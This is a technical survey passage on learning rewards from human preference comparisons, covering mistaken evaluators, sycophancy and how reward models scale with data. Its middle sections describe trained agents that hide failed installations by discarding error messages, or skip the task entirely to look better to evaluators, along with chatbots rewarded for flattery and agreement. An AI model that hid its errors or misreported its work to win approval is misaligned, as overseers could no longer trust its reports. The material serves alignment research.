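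Choosing comparisons that raise α can still help. Chen and colleagues trained a reward network with 84 parameters on 100 comparisons from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and then collected 50 more trajectories. The network reached 96 percent accuracy on the full set of 10,000 comparisons when these trajectories were chosen to raise α, and 77 percent when they were chosen at random. The labels came from the simulator's reward and the network received the true states, so the experiment tests the effect of coverage but not of wrong beliefs.

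The theorem rests on the same kind of assumption. Labels must follow the Bradley–Terry formula on average, and some parameter θ* within the allowed range must give the true reward. This rules out misspecification in which no parameter reproduces the raters' behaviour, but not cases where a wrong parameter reproduces it perfectly. With the overtrusted damage sensor, a weight of −0.5 predicts every preference frequency correctly, although the true penalty for damage is −1. If θ* stands for the −0.5 weight, all the assumptions about the labels hold, and the theorem correctly implies that the estimate converges to −0.5.

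When some comparisons use one sensor reading and others use two, no weight fits both groups, and the theorem does not apply. Chen and colleagues leave open whether any meaningful error bound is possible when the best parameters lie outside the set the program searches.

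## Mistaken evaluators and wrong preference models

Zolnouri and Cayci assume that the raters have correct beliefs and that only the learner makes mistakes. In the opposite case, which is at least as common, the learner has a perfect record of what happened in each trajectory, but the raters misjudge it or choose by some rule other than the Bradley–Terry formula.

The simplest fault in the labels is a constant bias. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study chatbots that agree with users' false beliefs. Suppose raters prefer an answer that agrees with a user's mistake over one that corrects it 60 percent of the time. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), the inverse of the logistic function σ. Shapira and colleagues prove that if the Bradley–Terry model can reproduce the raters' choices, the reward learned from unlimited data is higher for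 agreeing answers, on average, by the average log-odds that raters prefer them. In this example, that advantage is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. More comparisons only make the estimate of this number more precise. The correct advantage may well be negative, but the labels contain no evidence of that.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse evaluators who see observations instead of the full trajectory. The evaluator forms a belief about what happened and then follows the Bradley–Terry formula, using the expected total reward under that belief. The learner sees the full trajectory and fits a reward as if the evaluator had seen it too. If each trajectory always produces the same observations, unlimited comparisons lead the learner to the perceived return

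G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o)·G(s′),

up to an additive constant. Here G is the true return (the total reward of a trajectory), o is what the evaluator sees of trajectory s, and B(s′ | o) is the probability the evaluator then gives to trajectory s′. The learner ends up with an accurate model of how good each trajectory looks.

In the paper's main example, a software agent has to install a package called CUDA on a user's computer, and the evaluator reads only the log. The agent can install the package normally, skip it, or install it with a command that discards error messages. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure.

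For example, suppose the installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 4, a failure with a visible error −2, a hidden failure −3, and skipping the installation 0. An evaluator who sees an empty log thinks a hidden failure and a skipped installation are equally likely, so they value the empty log at −1.5.

| Action | True expected return | Return as the evaluator perceives it |
|---|---|---|
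| Install normally | 1 | 1 |
| Install and discard errors | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Skip | 0 | −1.5 |

An agent trained on these judgments learns to discard its error messages unless the evaluator suspects a hidden failure more than two-thirds of the time. Lang and colleagues calculated the corresponding threshold for their version, and in their simulations the trained agent switched behavior exactly at that threshold.

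They call this failure deceptive inflation. A policy shows deceptive inflation if, compared with the truly best policy, it looks better to the evaluator and makes the evaluator overestimate its return by more on average. The definition doesn't require the agent to intend anything.

The second failure, overjustification, occurs when a policy gives up true reward to reduce the evaluator's underestimation. In the example, the agent installs the NumPy package. The normal command prints nothing if it succeeds, and a verbose option prints a long log that the user would rather not have. Suppose the reward is 4 for a silent success, 3 for a verbose success, −1 for a failure (which always produces an error message), and 0 for skipping the installation, again with a 50 percent chance of success. The result depends on the probability the evaluator gives to a successful installation when the log is empty.

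| Action | True expected return | Perceived return, 10% trust | Perceived return, 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install normally | 1.5 | −0.3 | 1.3 |
| Install with the verbose option | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skip | 0 | 0.4 | 3.6 |

In this case, the agent doesn't learn the right action however much the evaluator trusts it. It learns to print long logs if the evaluator is suspicious and to do nothing if the evaluator is trusting. Doing nothing wins under a trusting evaluator because the agent gets the same credit for producing no output whether it installed the package or skipped it, and skipping never produces an error message.

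Theorem 4.5 of Lang and colleagues states that, when observations are deterministic, a policy that looks best without being best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, provided the truly best policy doesn't look best. This follows because the perceived return equals the true return plus the average overestimation minus the average underestimation. The policy that looks best has a higher perceived return but a lower true return than the best policy, so its overestimation minus its underestimation must be larger. Either its overestimation is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its underestimation is lower, which is overjustification.

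The exception is an evaluator who knows exactly which policy produced the trajectories, knows how the environment works and updates perfectly. For this evaluator, perceived and true returns agree on average. Someone who knew that the agent always discards errors, for example, would read every empty log as a failure. But training changes the policy. An evaluator may have correctly learned that half of earlier agents' empty logs concealed a failure, but that estimate would be wrong for an agent that now hides every error.

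### Inferring the reward from what evaluators believed

A learner that knows the evaluator's beliefs can try to correct for them. It looks for rewards that would explain the labels given what the evaluator believed, rather than rewards that would explain them if the evaluator had seen everything. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated evaluators in two versions of each installation example. Ordinary reward learning chose a suboptimal action in all four cases, and the corrected method chose the best action in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because their theory predicts that the labels in that case do not determine the return.

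That problem can remain even with unlimited data and a perfect model of the evaluator. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent discarded error messages. Suppose the evaluator sees that log and considers both cases equally likely. From the labels, we can then learn only the average value of the two kinds of success, which is 4. Every label has the same probability whether both are worth 4 or a normal success is worth 2 and a success with discarded errors is worth 6.

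With the second set of values, discarding errors has an expected return of 1.5 and installing normally has a return of 0, so the best action changes. The learner has to choose without knowing which set is right. Even if it chooses at random, its expected loss is at least 0.375 under one of the two sets. This lower bound doesn't depend on N.

Theorem 5.2 describes this remaining freedom in general. Two return functions produce identical labels if and only if their difference, apart from a constant, averages to zero under every belief the evaluator's observations can lead to. The difference must also be the sum of some reward function over the steps. Lang and colleagues call the set of such differences the ambiguity. In their NumPy example, the second requirement removes the ambiguity, so the labels determine the return.

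Even then, the learner has to know what the evaluator believed. In the first table the evaluator gave a hidden failure a probability of 50 percent and valued the empty log at −1.5. Suppose the learner already has the right values for success, skipping and visible errors, but assumes that the evaluator gave a hidden failure a probability of 90 percent. It then infers that a hidden failure is worth −1.5/0.9, or −1.67, instead of −3. With that value, installing with discarded errors scores 1.17, which is higher than a normal installation. A learner that assumed 51 percent would infer −2.94 and make the right choice.

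Theorem 5.4 generalises the second, milder case. If there is no ambiguity and the assumed beliefs are close enough to the real ones, the error in the inferred return is at most proportional to the error in the beliefs. The constant can be large when the evaluator's beliefs barely distinguish between return functions. Like the bias from a wrong sensor model, this error doesn't shrink with more labels.

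Specifying a probability for every possible trajectory after every possible observation is impractical except in small examples, and people don't think that way. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe an evaluator's beliefs in terms of features. (Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.) A trajectory has certain features to certain degrees, and the evaluator may believe it has them to different degrees. The evaluator's score is the usual weighted sum of the features, computed from the degrees the evaluator believes.

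One motivating case is an early experiment with a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watched a video and sometimes believed that the hand held the ball when the hand was only in front of it. If the learner attaches their approval to what the hand did, it learns that hovering in front of a ball is good, whereas if it attaches the approval to what they believed, it correctly learns that grasping is good. The same approach covers evaluators who see everything but understand only part of it, such as a person who reads every line of a mathematical proof and is still wrong about whether it is correct.

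Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the labels leave no ambiguity about the return. This holds, in particular, when the believed features span every combination of features that the environment can produce. Suppose an evaluator of the cleaning robot can't see the vases and assumes that the robot breaks one vase for each room it cleans. Their labels then determine only the sum of the weights on rooms and vases. Showing them more varied trajectories doesn't help, even if rooms and vases vary independently, because the evaluator still assumes one broken vase per cleaned room.

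Lang and Forré show that the learner infers the right return even if the assumed model doesn't match the evaluator exactly, provided that the model is complete and "covers" the true one, meaning that it can represent every combination of returns and feedback that the true model allows. A larger feature set makes covering easier but completeness harder, because the same labels must determine more weights. Lang and Forré suggest building the feature set from the internal representations of large AI models, which they present as a preliminary proposal for others to test.

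### Beliefs about what the agent can do

Raters can also see a trajectory correctly but be wrong about what would come next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a long one away from it. The cliff road is better if the car drives excellently. A rater who prefers that road because they overestimate the car's abilities may train a car that drives only moderately well to take it.

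In this preference model, the rater scores each action by its advantage, which is how much better it is than the agent's average behaviour in that situation, assuming the agent then continues as the rater expects. Suppose a risky action leads to a situation where the agent wins or loses 1, while a safe action leads to 0. A rater who thinks the agent will win 90 percent of the time values the risky action at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and prefers it with probability σ(0.8), or 69 percent. If the trained agent actually wins only 40 percent of the time, the risky action is worth −0.2. With more labels from raters who hold the same mistaken belief, the measured preference rate gets closer to 69 percent, which still favours the risky action.

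Dandekar and colleagues tested whether people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities affect their preferences. When they used priming to change those beliefs, participants' preferences changed by a statistically significant amount. This is direct evidence that a label is not a judgment of the recorded trajectory alone, so the same two clips can get different labels depending on what the instructions imply about the agent.

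Assuming a perfect agent is often the wrong correction. In experiments with synthetic preferences, the agent usually performed best when the simulated rater's belief about its ability was closest to an ideal belief, meaning one whose labels lead to the best policy that training on the given pairs can produce. This ideal depends partly on the amount of data. With unlimited noise-free preferences and an agent able to represent any policy, the rater should assume optimal behaviour, because training can then achieve it. With few labels or a limited agent, the same assumption can be harmful. So a rater who overestimates the agent does less damage as data grow if and only if the agent becomes as good as the rater thinks.

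### When no reward reproduces the choices

The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a single score, so it can't represent preferences that form a cycle. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four answers to a user who holds a false belief. A and B agree with the user, while C and D correct the mistake. Three of the six pairwise comparisons between these answers form a cycle.

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Prediction of the best Bradley–Terry fit |
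|---|---|---|
| B against D | 98% | 58% |
| D against C | 94% | 40% |
| C against B | 64% | 53% |

The log-odds favour agreement by 0.32 on average across all pairs of an agreeing and a correcting answer, weighted by how often the chatbot produces each. With unlimited data, the learned reward still scores agreeing answers about 0.07 lower than correcting ones. It would have favoured agreement by 0.32 if the preferences had fitted the model.

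The reversal comes mostly from one comparison. B's 98 percent win rate over D has log-odds of 3.9 and dominates the average. The fitted lead of B over D is only 0.3, rather than 3.9, because D usually beats C and C usually beats B.

Cyclical preferences have no underlying reward that could determine whether the fitted reward or the average log-odds summarizes them better. In the same data, agreeing answers win only 48 percent of their comparisons with correcting ones. When every answer has its own score, the Bradley–Terry fit must reproduce this overall win rate exactly, because the first-order conditions match each answer's total wins and the comparisons within each group cancel. The fit therefore preserves the win rate but reverses the average log-odds.

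Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with a correction and still have a lower average reward, even when the preference model is exactly right. Suppose 90 percent of agreeing answers each beat the correction 60 percent of the time, and the other 10 percent are so bad that they win only 1 percent of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54 percent of comparisons overall, but their average reward is about 0.09 lower than the correction's. Shapira and colleagues prove that the average reward can be lower even when the win rate is arbitrarily close to 100 percent.

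They also give a condition that rules out a reversal. If the actual and fitted probabilities for these mixed pairs all lie between δ and 1 − δ, the learned reward gap is at least

average log-odds − ε / (δ(1 − δ)),

where ε is the model's average error in predicting those pairs. In the four-answer example δ is 0.02, so the average error would have to be below 0.6 percentage points to guarantee a positive gap. It is actually about 17 points. The condition is more useful where preferences are moderate. With all probabilities between 20 and 80 percent, an average error of 5 points would be small enough.

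A reward class that is too simple has a similar effect, even if raters are consistent. Suppose the first broken vase lowers people's reward by 1 and the second lowers it by a further 3, but the learner must give every broken vase the same weight. Half the comparisons are between zero and one broken vase, and half are between one and two. Raters prefer the trajectory with fewer broken vases 73 percent of the time in the first group and 95 percent in the second. Both groups differ by one vase, so the learner fits the average of 84 percent, which gives a weight of −1.67. A robot using that weight would reject a plan that breaks one vase for a benefit of 1.3, though people would accept it, and would break a second vase for a benefit of 2, though people would not accept that.

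Nika and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, analyse this kind of error for linear rewards. They assume that the best linear reward is within a certain distance of the true one. Their bound on how far the trained policy falls short includes a term proportional to that distance, and more data do not reduce this term. This is only an upper bound, but the vase example shows that such an error can occur.

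Nika and colleagues compare this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without first fitting a reward model. DPO applies the Bradley–Terry formula to an implied reward. This reward is a constant, called the temperature, multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the new policy and its probability under a reference policy. They find that a suitable temperature limits the mismatch, so DPO's bound can still shrink towards zero as data grow.

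The comparison depends on the assumption that the true reward lies outside the linear reward class, while the best regularised policy (the best one when training penalises departures from the reference policy) lies inside the class that DPO searches. That policy class can therefore express the preferences, since DPO's formula recovers the true reward from the best regularised policy and the reference policy, up to a constant for each question. A richer reward class could remove the reward model's disadvantage.

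DPO does not avoid the problem of mistaken evaluators. Lang and colleagues point out that its implied reward matches the evaluators' judgments as closely as possible, so when evaluators see only part of what happened, DPO arrives at the same perceived return. With such evaluators, it would also learn to discard the error messages.

### When two worlds produce the same labels

A learner with a better sensor model could have recovered the true penalty for damage from the same labels. With some other faults, the labels don't contain enough information for any learner to recover the true reward. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) prove a lower bound on the regret such faults cause, which holds for every method.

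In their setting, the learner produces one trajectory in each of K episodes. Each of M sources, such as different annotators, then labels whether it prefers that trajectory to one from a fixed reference policy. A source's probability of preferring the learner's trajectory may differ from an ideal rater's, but for each source these differences sum to at most ω over all episodes. The loss in an episode is the probability that the ideal rater prefers the best policy over the reference policy, minus the same probability for the learner's policy.

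The proof uses two worlds with two actions.

1. In the first world, the ideal rater prefers action 1 to the reference with probability ½ + Δ, and is indifferent between action 2 and the reference.
2. In the second world the two actions swap roles.
3. In both worlds, every source answers every question by tossing a fair coin.
4. A source deviates from the ideal by Δ when the learner takes the better action and by nothing otherwise. Setting Δ to ω/K, or to ¼ if that is smaller, keeps the total within the budget.

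The labels have the same distribution in both worlds, so the learner's behaviour does too. If it takes action 1 in a share p of the episodes, it is wrong in a share 1 − p of them in the first world and p in the second. Averaged over the two worlds, it is wrong half the time and loses Δ/2 per episode. More sources don't reduce this loss, because they only add more coin tosses.

Whether this loss per episode persists depends on how the budget grows.

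| Episodes | Loss per episode, total budget fixed at 50 | Loss per episode, budget of 5% of the episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 10,000 | 0.0025 | 0.025 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000025 | 0.025 |

With a fixed budget, the sources' average deviation from the ideal must approach zero as episodes accumulate, and so does the loss per episode. The loss per episode stays constant only if the budget grows in proportion to the number of episodes, K. This happens when sources keep deviating by the same average amount, as with a permanent bias toward agreeable answers. The theorem implies that no method can guarantee a vanishing loss per episode knowing only the average size of the deviation. It doesn't imply that every permanent bias is harmful, because the result is for the least favourable deviation.

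Shi and colleagues also give an algorithm that matches the lower bound when the dynamics of the environment are known. For a fixed number of features, its total loss is on the order of √(K/M) + ω, ignoring logarithms. With 10,000 episodes and a budget ω of 10, the first term falls from 100 with one source to 10 with a hundred sources. Beyond that, ω is the larger term, and adding annotators does not reduce it. They also show that a standard method that pools all labels as if they were unbiased can lose far more, on the order of ω√K, or 1,000 in this example.

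Not every bound on learning from biased feedback establishes a lasting error. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, also uses two worlds, which differ only in a share α of "hard" situations. In the proof, labels from these situations lean one way in the first world and the other way in the second, by ε on either side of 50 percent. After n questions, the learner's shortfall in at least one world is no smaller than

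(γ/4)·exp(−n·α·κ(ε)),

where γ measures how much the choice between the two worlds matters and κ(ε) is the information in one label from a hard situation. If 5 percent of situations are hard and the labels there split 60 to 40, the bound is 0.17γ after 100 questions, 0.004γ after 1,000 and less than 10⁻¹⁸γ after 10,000. Despite the paper's subtitle, *Why the Gap Always Wins*, a lower bound that falls exponentially is compatible with a gap that closes. It shows that learning is slow when informative situations are rare. Gaikwad also calculates that a learner told which situations are hard could reduce the shortfall to 1 percent of γ with about 4,600 questions.

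However, the paper's description of the labels doesn't fit this calculation. In the paper, labels favour the truly better action with probability ½ + ε in the first world and ½ − ε in the second. Suppose there are two actions, with action 1 better in the first world and action 2 better in the second. If ε = 0.1, labels favour action 1 60 percent of the time in the first world. In the second, they favour action 2 40 percent of the time, so they again favour action 1 60 percent of the time. The label probabilities are then identical in both worlds, as in the construction of Shi and colleagues, and the gap really would be permanent. But neither the 4,600 questions nor any other number would be enough to tell the two worlds apart.

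## What adding preference data has done for language-model reward models

A reward model for a chatbot is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a score for an answer instead of predicting the next word. Developers train it on preference comparisons with the same Bradley–Terry fit as in the robot examples. If something other than sampling error limits such a model, its performance should rise quickly with the first comparisons and then stop improving as more are added.

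Nobody appears to have tested Zolnouri and Cayci's theorem on a language model, and their own experiments use only synthetic data. They name conversation as a motivating case, where the hidden state would be the user's goals and beliefs, and the observations would be the user's words, sorted into a manageable number of categories. The reward models in the studies below read the text directly and compute no explicit beliefs about the user, so there is no belief error ε_b to measure. The evidence is therefore indirect, and comes mostly from studies that vary the number or quality of comparisons and measure how a score changes.

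### Diminishing returns without a lasting error

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied reward models using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, so they knew the true reward of every answer. They varied the amount of training data but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied that effect again in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then used each reward model to choose the highest-scoring of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions, and used the gold model to measure how much better the chosen answers were than an average answer.

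The gain grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for a straight line. Log M explained 99.0 percent, and the data for that model cannot distinguish it from √(log M). For the larger models with noise-free labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better.

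The theory behind the formula treats the rewards of different answers as independent draws from a bell curve, so the labels from M comparisons give information about at most 2M answers. The best of n draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ is, on average, at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean, so even a perfect learner gains very slowly from extra comparisons. Under the fitted formula, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds slightly less than going from 3,000 to 30,000. The curve looks like a plateau on a linear axis, but it keeps rising.

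Aouad and colleagues also repeated the experiment with noisy labels, drawn at random using Bradley–Terry probabilities, and 33.6 percent of these differed from the noise-free labels. The gains followed the same trend, with a slightly looser fit.

This is good evidence that adding comparisons keeps helping when the labels are right on average. It can't reveal a limit caused by raters' mistakes, because the same gold model produced the labels and scored the result. The larger datasets also covered more questions. Every question had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two questions and the largest a thousand. Some of the gain may come from this wider range of questions.

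### Fifteen million forum votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, built a much larger dataset of about 15 million comparisons from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They paired answers to the same question and treated the answer with more net votes in each pair as preferred. They trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters once on each pair and tracked the loss on 12 test sets from other sources.

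| Test sets | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with deliberate flaws | Improves with data | Improves with data | Improves with data |
| Questions with checkable answers | Improves on none | Improves slightly on two, worsens on some harder ones | Improves on all |
| Opinions of people or of GPT-4 | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

The second row shows how a limit on model size can look like a limit on data. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on hard science questions when trained on forum votes, but someone who trained only the 7-billion-parameter model on the same votes might have concluded that they contain nothing useful about those questions.

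The third row is harder to explain. Wang and colleagues suspect a conflict over style. Early in training, their model was right 82 percent of the time when the preferred answer was the longer one and only 57 percent when it was the shorter one. The first figure stayed about the same during training, while the second rose steadily. The model therefore came to rely less on length, which may have hurt it on test sets whose raters like long answers.

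To check whether style was the explanation, Wang and colleagues adjusted the test results for length and formatting. The adjustment made a large difference for crowdsourced and GPT-4 opinions but little on HelpSteer2, a dataset that trained annotators labelled under written guidelines. More training data also failed to improve results on HelpSteer2, so style can't be the whole explanation, and they leave the question open.

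The position of a plateau also depends on the benchmark, even within a single training run. When the 72-billion-parameter model chose the best of 256 answers, its results on Alpaca Eval peaked after 600,000 training pairs, while its results on Arena Hard improved until 10 million. Both benchmarks use an AI judge, but Arena Hard's instructions call for concise answers, and Alpaca Eval scores rise strongly with length. When the reward model was tested directly on opinion data, its scores levelled off at around 3 million pairs.

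Despite the flat opinion scores, the forum votes helped the model predict opinions once it also trained on some comparisons closer to the target. Wang and colleagues trained the 72-billion-parameter model further on about 7,000 comparisons from HelpSteer2. Its accuracy on human preferences from a public chatbot-comparison site was 66.7 percent if it had first trained on the forum votes and 64.8 percent if it had not. The forum votes helped less when the second stage used a different set of 800,000 comparisons, where the figures were 68.9 and 68.1 percent.

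### Differences that come from the starting model

A reward model can also retain biases from the language model it is built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading open reward models score every token in their vocabulary (a token is a word or part of one) as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Compared with the models built on Google's Gemma, those built on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher and words about relationships, such as "love", lower.

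Those ten models differed in many ways, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma. They used the same settings and comparisons for both, with datasets of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 pairs. The gap was smaller with larger datasets, and removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs. In a separate run on 77,000 pairs from another source, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training.

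Two other results suggest that 100,000 comparisons is not a general threshold. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both of the others after that many. A Llama model and a Gemma model from another team still differed widely from each other after more than 630,000, but this may be because that team's training method deliberately preserves parts of the original language model.

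The labels were identical, so they can't have caused the difference. One plausible cause is that ordinary comparisons of long answers contain little information about one-word answers to questions about values. The starting point determines the reward where the data don't, much as a small ridge penalty picks one set of weights out of many that fit equally well. More ordinary comparisons would then close the gap slowly or not at all, whereas comparisons about values might close it quickly. Christian and colleagues did not test this.

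### Curation against volume

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest case of extra data adding nothing. The team gathered preference pairs from public datasets, many labeled by language models, and added 12 million of them, uncurated, to a small, carefully checked seed set. The resulting model's average score on a set of reward-model benchmarks was no higher than that of the model trained on the seed set alone.

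When they curated the pool first, scores rose steadily, with the largest gain in the stage that added the most pairs. Training on an apparently random sample of 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8 percent of the total at the time, was enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

Their curation had two stages. In the first, people labelled a core set of pairs under a strict protocol, and language models then labelled more, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. In the second, reward models trained on those labels sorted the millions of remaining pairs, kept those whose labels matched their predictions, and sent doubtful ones back to the language models.

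The main 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 26 million curated pairs, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. An experimental version that also used some discarded pairs with their labels reversed averaged 88.6. Reversing labels should help only if those labels were wrong more often than right, and collecting more pairs of the same kind would have added more wrong labels.

Pooling datasets didn't help either. Liu and colleagues trained one model on each popular public dataset and one on all of them together. The best single-dataset model averaged 69.4, and the combined model averaged 68.9. The half-point difference may be chance, but if the amount of data were the limit, the combined model should have scored clearly higher.

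Reward models trained on the same number of forum pairs scored very differently depending on the source. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites. On RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, it scored 69.0 with pairs from Quora, 77.0 with Reddit and 84.4 with Stack Exchange. A model trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics board scored 83.3, so narrowing the range of subjects lowered the Stack Exchange score by only 1.1 points.

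Liu and colleagues also tested which part of human curation helped. They gave the same annotators three similar subsets of pairs, with different information for each.

| What the annotators had | Average score of the reward model |
|---|---|
| No new annotation (seed set only) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and both answers | 71.4 |
| The same, plus notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
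| The full protocol, including search engines and AI tools | 74.2 |

Before annotation, models trained on the three subsets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the step from 71.4 to 72.1 could be chance. The step to 74.2 is too large for that, and suggests that the annotators' lack of information was holding the scores down, as with the evaluators who could read only an installation log. The effect reflects filtering as well as better labels, because the annotators also discarded pairs they couldn't decide.

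A reward model can also plateau after a few thousand training examples. In *CDRRM* (2026), a generator writes a rubric, a list of criteria for the question, and a judge uses it to compare two answers. The system's average score was 85.6 with 1,000 training examples for the generator and 86.0 with 12,000. The judge improved markedly between 1,000 and 3,000 examples, then stayed level up to 20,000. The paper credits the rubrics with making the task easy to learn. The underlying language models may also have already been able to compare answers and needed only a few examples to learn the format. These scores are consistent with both explanations.

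### Flattery, length and vagueness

A benchmark average can hide an error that affects only some answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors using pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. They had a language model rewrite answers to be longer, use lists, contain more jargon, flatter the user, or be vaguer. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority vote served as the human preference. They tested four open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and three commercial language models acting as judges.

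Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent of cases, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing. The rate was above 50 percent for vagueness and jargon but only about 15 percent for lists. These pairs isolate features that were likely to cause errors, so the rates don't describe ordinary answers. In a human evaluation by Liu and colleagues, for example, their 8-billion-parameter model agreed with people 81 percent of the time.

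The commercial judges chose the flattering answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues traced the errors to the training data by examining 2,500 of the comparisons on which all four reward models had trained. When only one answer used a list, the label favoured it 65.5 percent of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4 percent. In the rewritten pairs, the five features had a slightly negative correlation with human choices on average (−0.12) but a clearly positive one with the reward models' choices (+0.36).

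A simple calculation shows how a preference of only 54.4 percent could cause this. Suppose the answers in those pairs were otherwise equally good. The fit would then give jargon a bonus of 0.18, the log-odds of that preference. In most comparisons, larger differences in quality would outweigh the bonus. But when two answers differ only in jargon, the reward model would always score the one with jargon higher, while raters would prefer it 54.4 percent of the time.

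Adding comparisons makes this worse. With 100 training pairs of this kind, sampling noise would turn the bonus for jargon negative about 19 percent of the time. With 1,000 pairs, that would happen about 0.3 percent of the time, so the reward model would almost always favour jargon.

A reward model can learn to favor jargon even if raters don't. Answers with technical terms may have been more accurate on average, in which case the labels were right and the reward model credited the wrong feature. Pairs in which the vaguer or more technical answer is worse would separate style from accuracy.

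Bharadwaj and colleagues created such pairs from existing comparisons in which neither answer had the feature. They had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, then labelled the preferred answer as better than the altered one. After further training on a mix of these counterexamples and ordinary comparisons, average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and the average score on RewardBench hardly changed.

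| Feature | Change in disagreement with the human majority |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Flattery | +3.8 points (40.6 to 44.4 percent) |
| Lists | +4.7 points (12.6 to 17.3 percent) |

The two increases amount to only four or five test pairs in a hundred. They probably arose because the counterexamples penalised lists and flattery, even though the reward models already chose lists about as often as people did and flattery somewhat less often. The extra training therefore pushed the models below the human rate for lists and further below it for flattery.

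The study did not vary the amount of ordinary data, so it doesn't show directly that more of it would have failed. The forum experiment provides partial evidence about length. Longer answers tended to get more votes, but the models' predictions depended on length even more than the votes did, and this dependence declined as data accumulated. Extra comparisons can therefore remove a shortcut that the labels don't support, but if the labels themselves favour length, a model that fits them better will still favour it.

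### How to read a plateau

When a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons stops rising, the least worrying explanation is noise in the test labels. If the answers in every test pair differ by 1 in true reward, even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly matches only 73 percent of the labels. The learned reward can keep improving even when label noise limits measured accuracy. In the noisy-label experiment of Aouad and colleagues, a perfect ranking would have matched only 66.4 percent of the training labels, yet the reward models kept picking better answers as the number of comparisons increased.

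Limited model size and narrow coverage can flatten the curve in the same way. Systematic bias is harder to detect because it may cause no visible plateau. If the same raters label the training and test pairs, test accuracy keeps rising as the model learns their mistakes. A limit appears only when the test labels come from people with different biases or better information.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions could be one source of shared mistakes, because they could change what raters reward, for example by making them favour answers with immediate emotional validation. If such changes persisted and pushed in one direction, more labels would not average them out. The paper proposes a way to test this hypothesis but reports no measurements.

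Shared errors can limit the information in a single dataset even if they average to zero over many projects. Suppose any two raters' errors on a question have a correlation of 0.01. Then 10,000 labels are worth about 99 independent labels, and no number of labels is worth more than 100 independent ones.

Relabelling a sample with better-informed judges helps to tell these causes apart. The judges might run the code for a software question or check the sources for a factual one. The comparison also needs a control group of pairs that several ordinary raters relabel. If each rater is independently right 75 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 84 percent of the time and a majority of seven 93 percent. But if all raters misjudge the same quarter of the pairs, the majority is right 75 percent of the time however many of them vote. If repeated ordinary labels come to match the informed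 ones, the problem was noise; otherwise, the raters share a mistake.

The direction of the errors is also informative. Suppose informed judges relabel 1,000 pairs and find the longer answer better in 600 and the shorter one better in 400.

| | Old labels wrong when the longer answer is better | Old labels wrong when the shorter answer is better | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 120 of 600 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) | 200 |
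| Bias towards length | 60 of 600 (10%) | 140 of 400 (35%) | 200 |

In both cases the old labels agree with the informed ones 80 percent of the time, so we can't tell noise from bias using the overall agreement rate. We can tell them apart by comparing the error rates within each group, provided the quality gaps are about equally large in both groups.

If the old labels mostly hold up, the fault lies with the reward model or its inputs, and further experiments can locate it.

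| Cause of the plateau | What should raise the score | Where the errors are |
|---|---|---|
| Model too small | A larger model trained on the same pairs | Even in pairs from the training set |
| Narrow coverage | Comparisons of new kinds of answers | Mostly in unfamiliar kinds of answers |
| Wrong or missing information about what raters compared | Corrected inputs for the same pairs and labels | In pairs where that information matters, even with a larger model |

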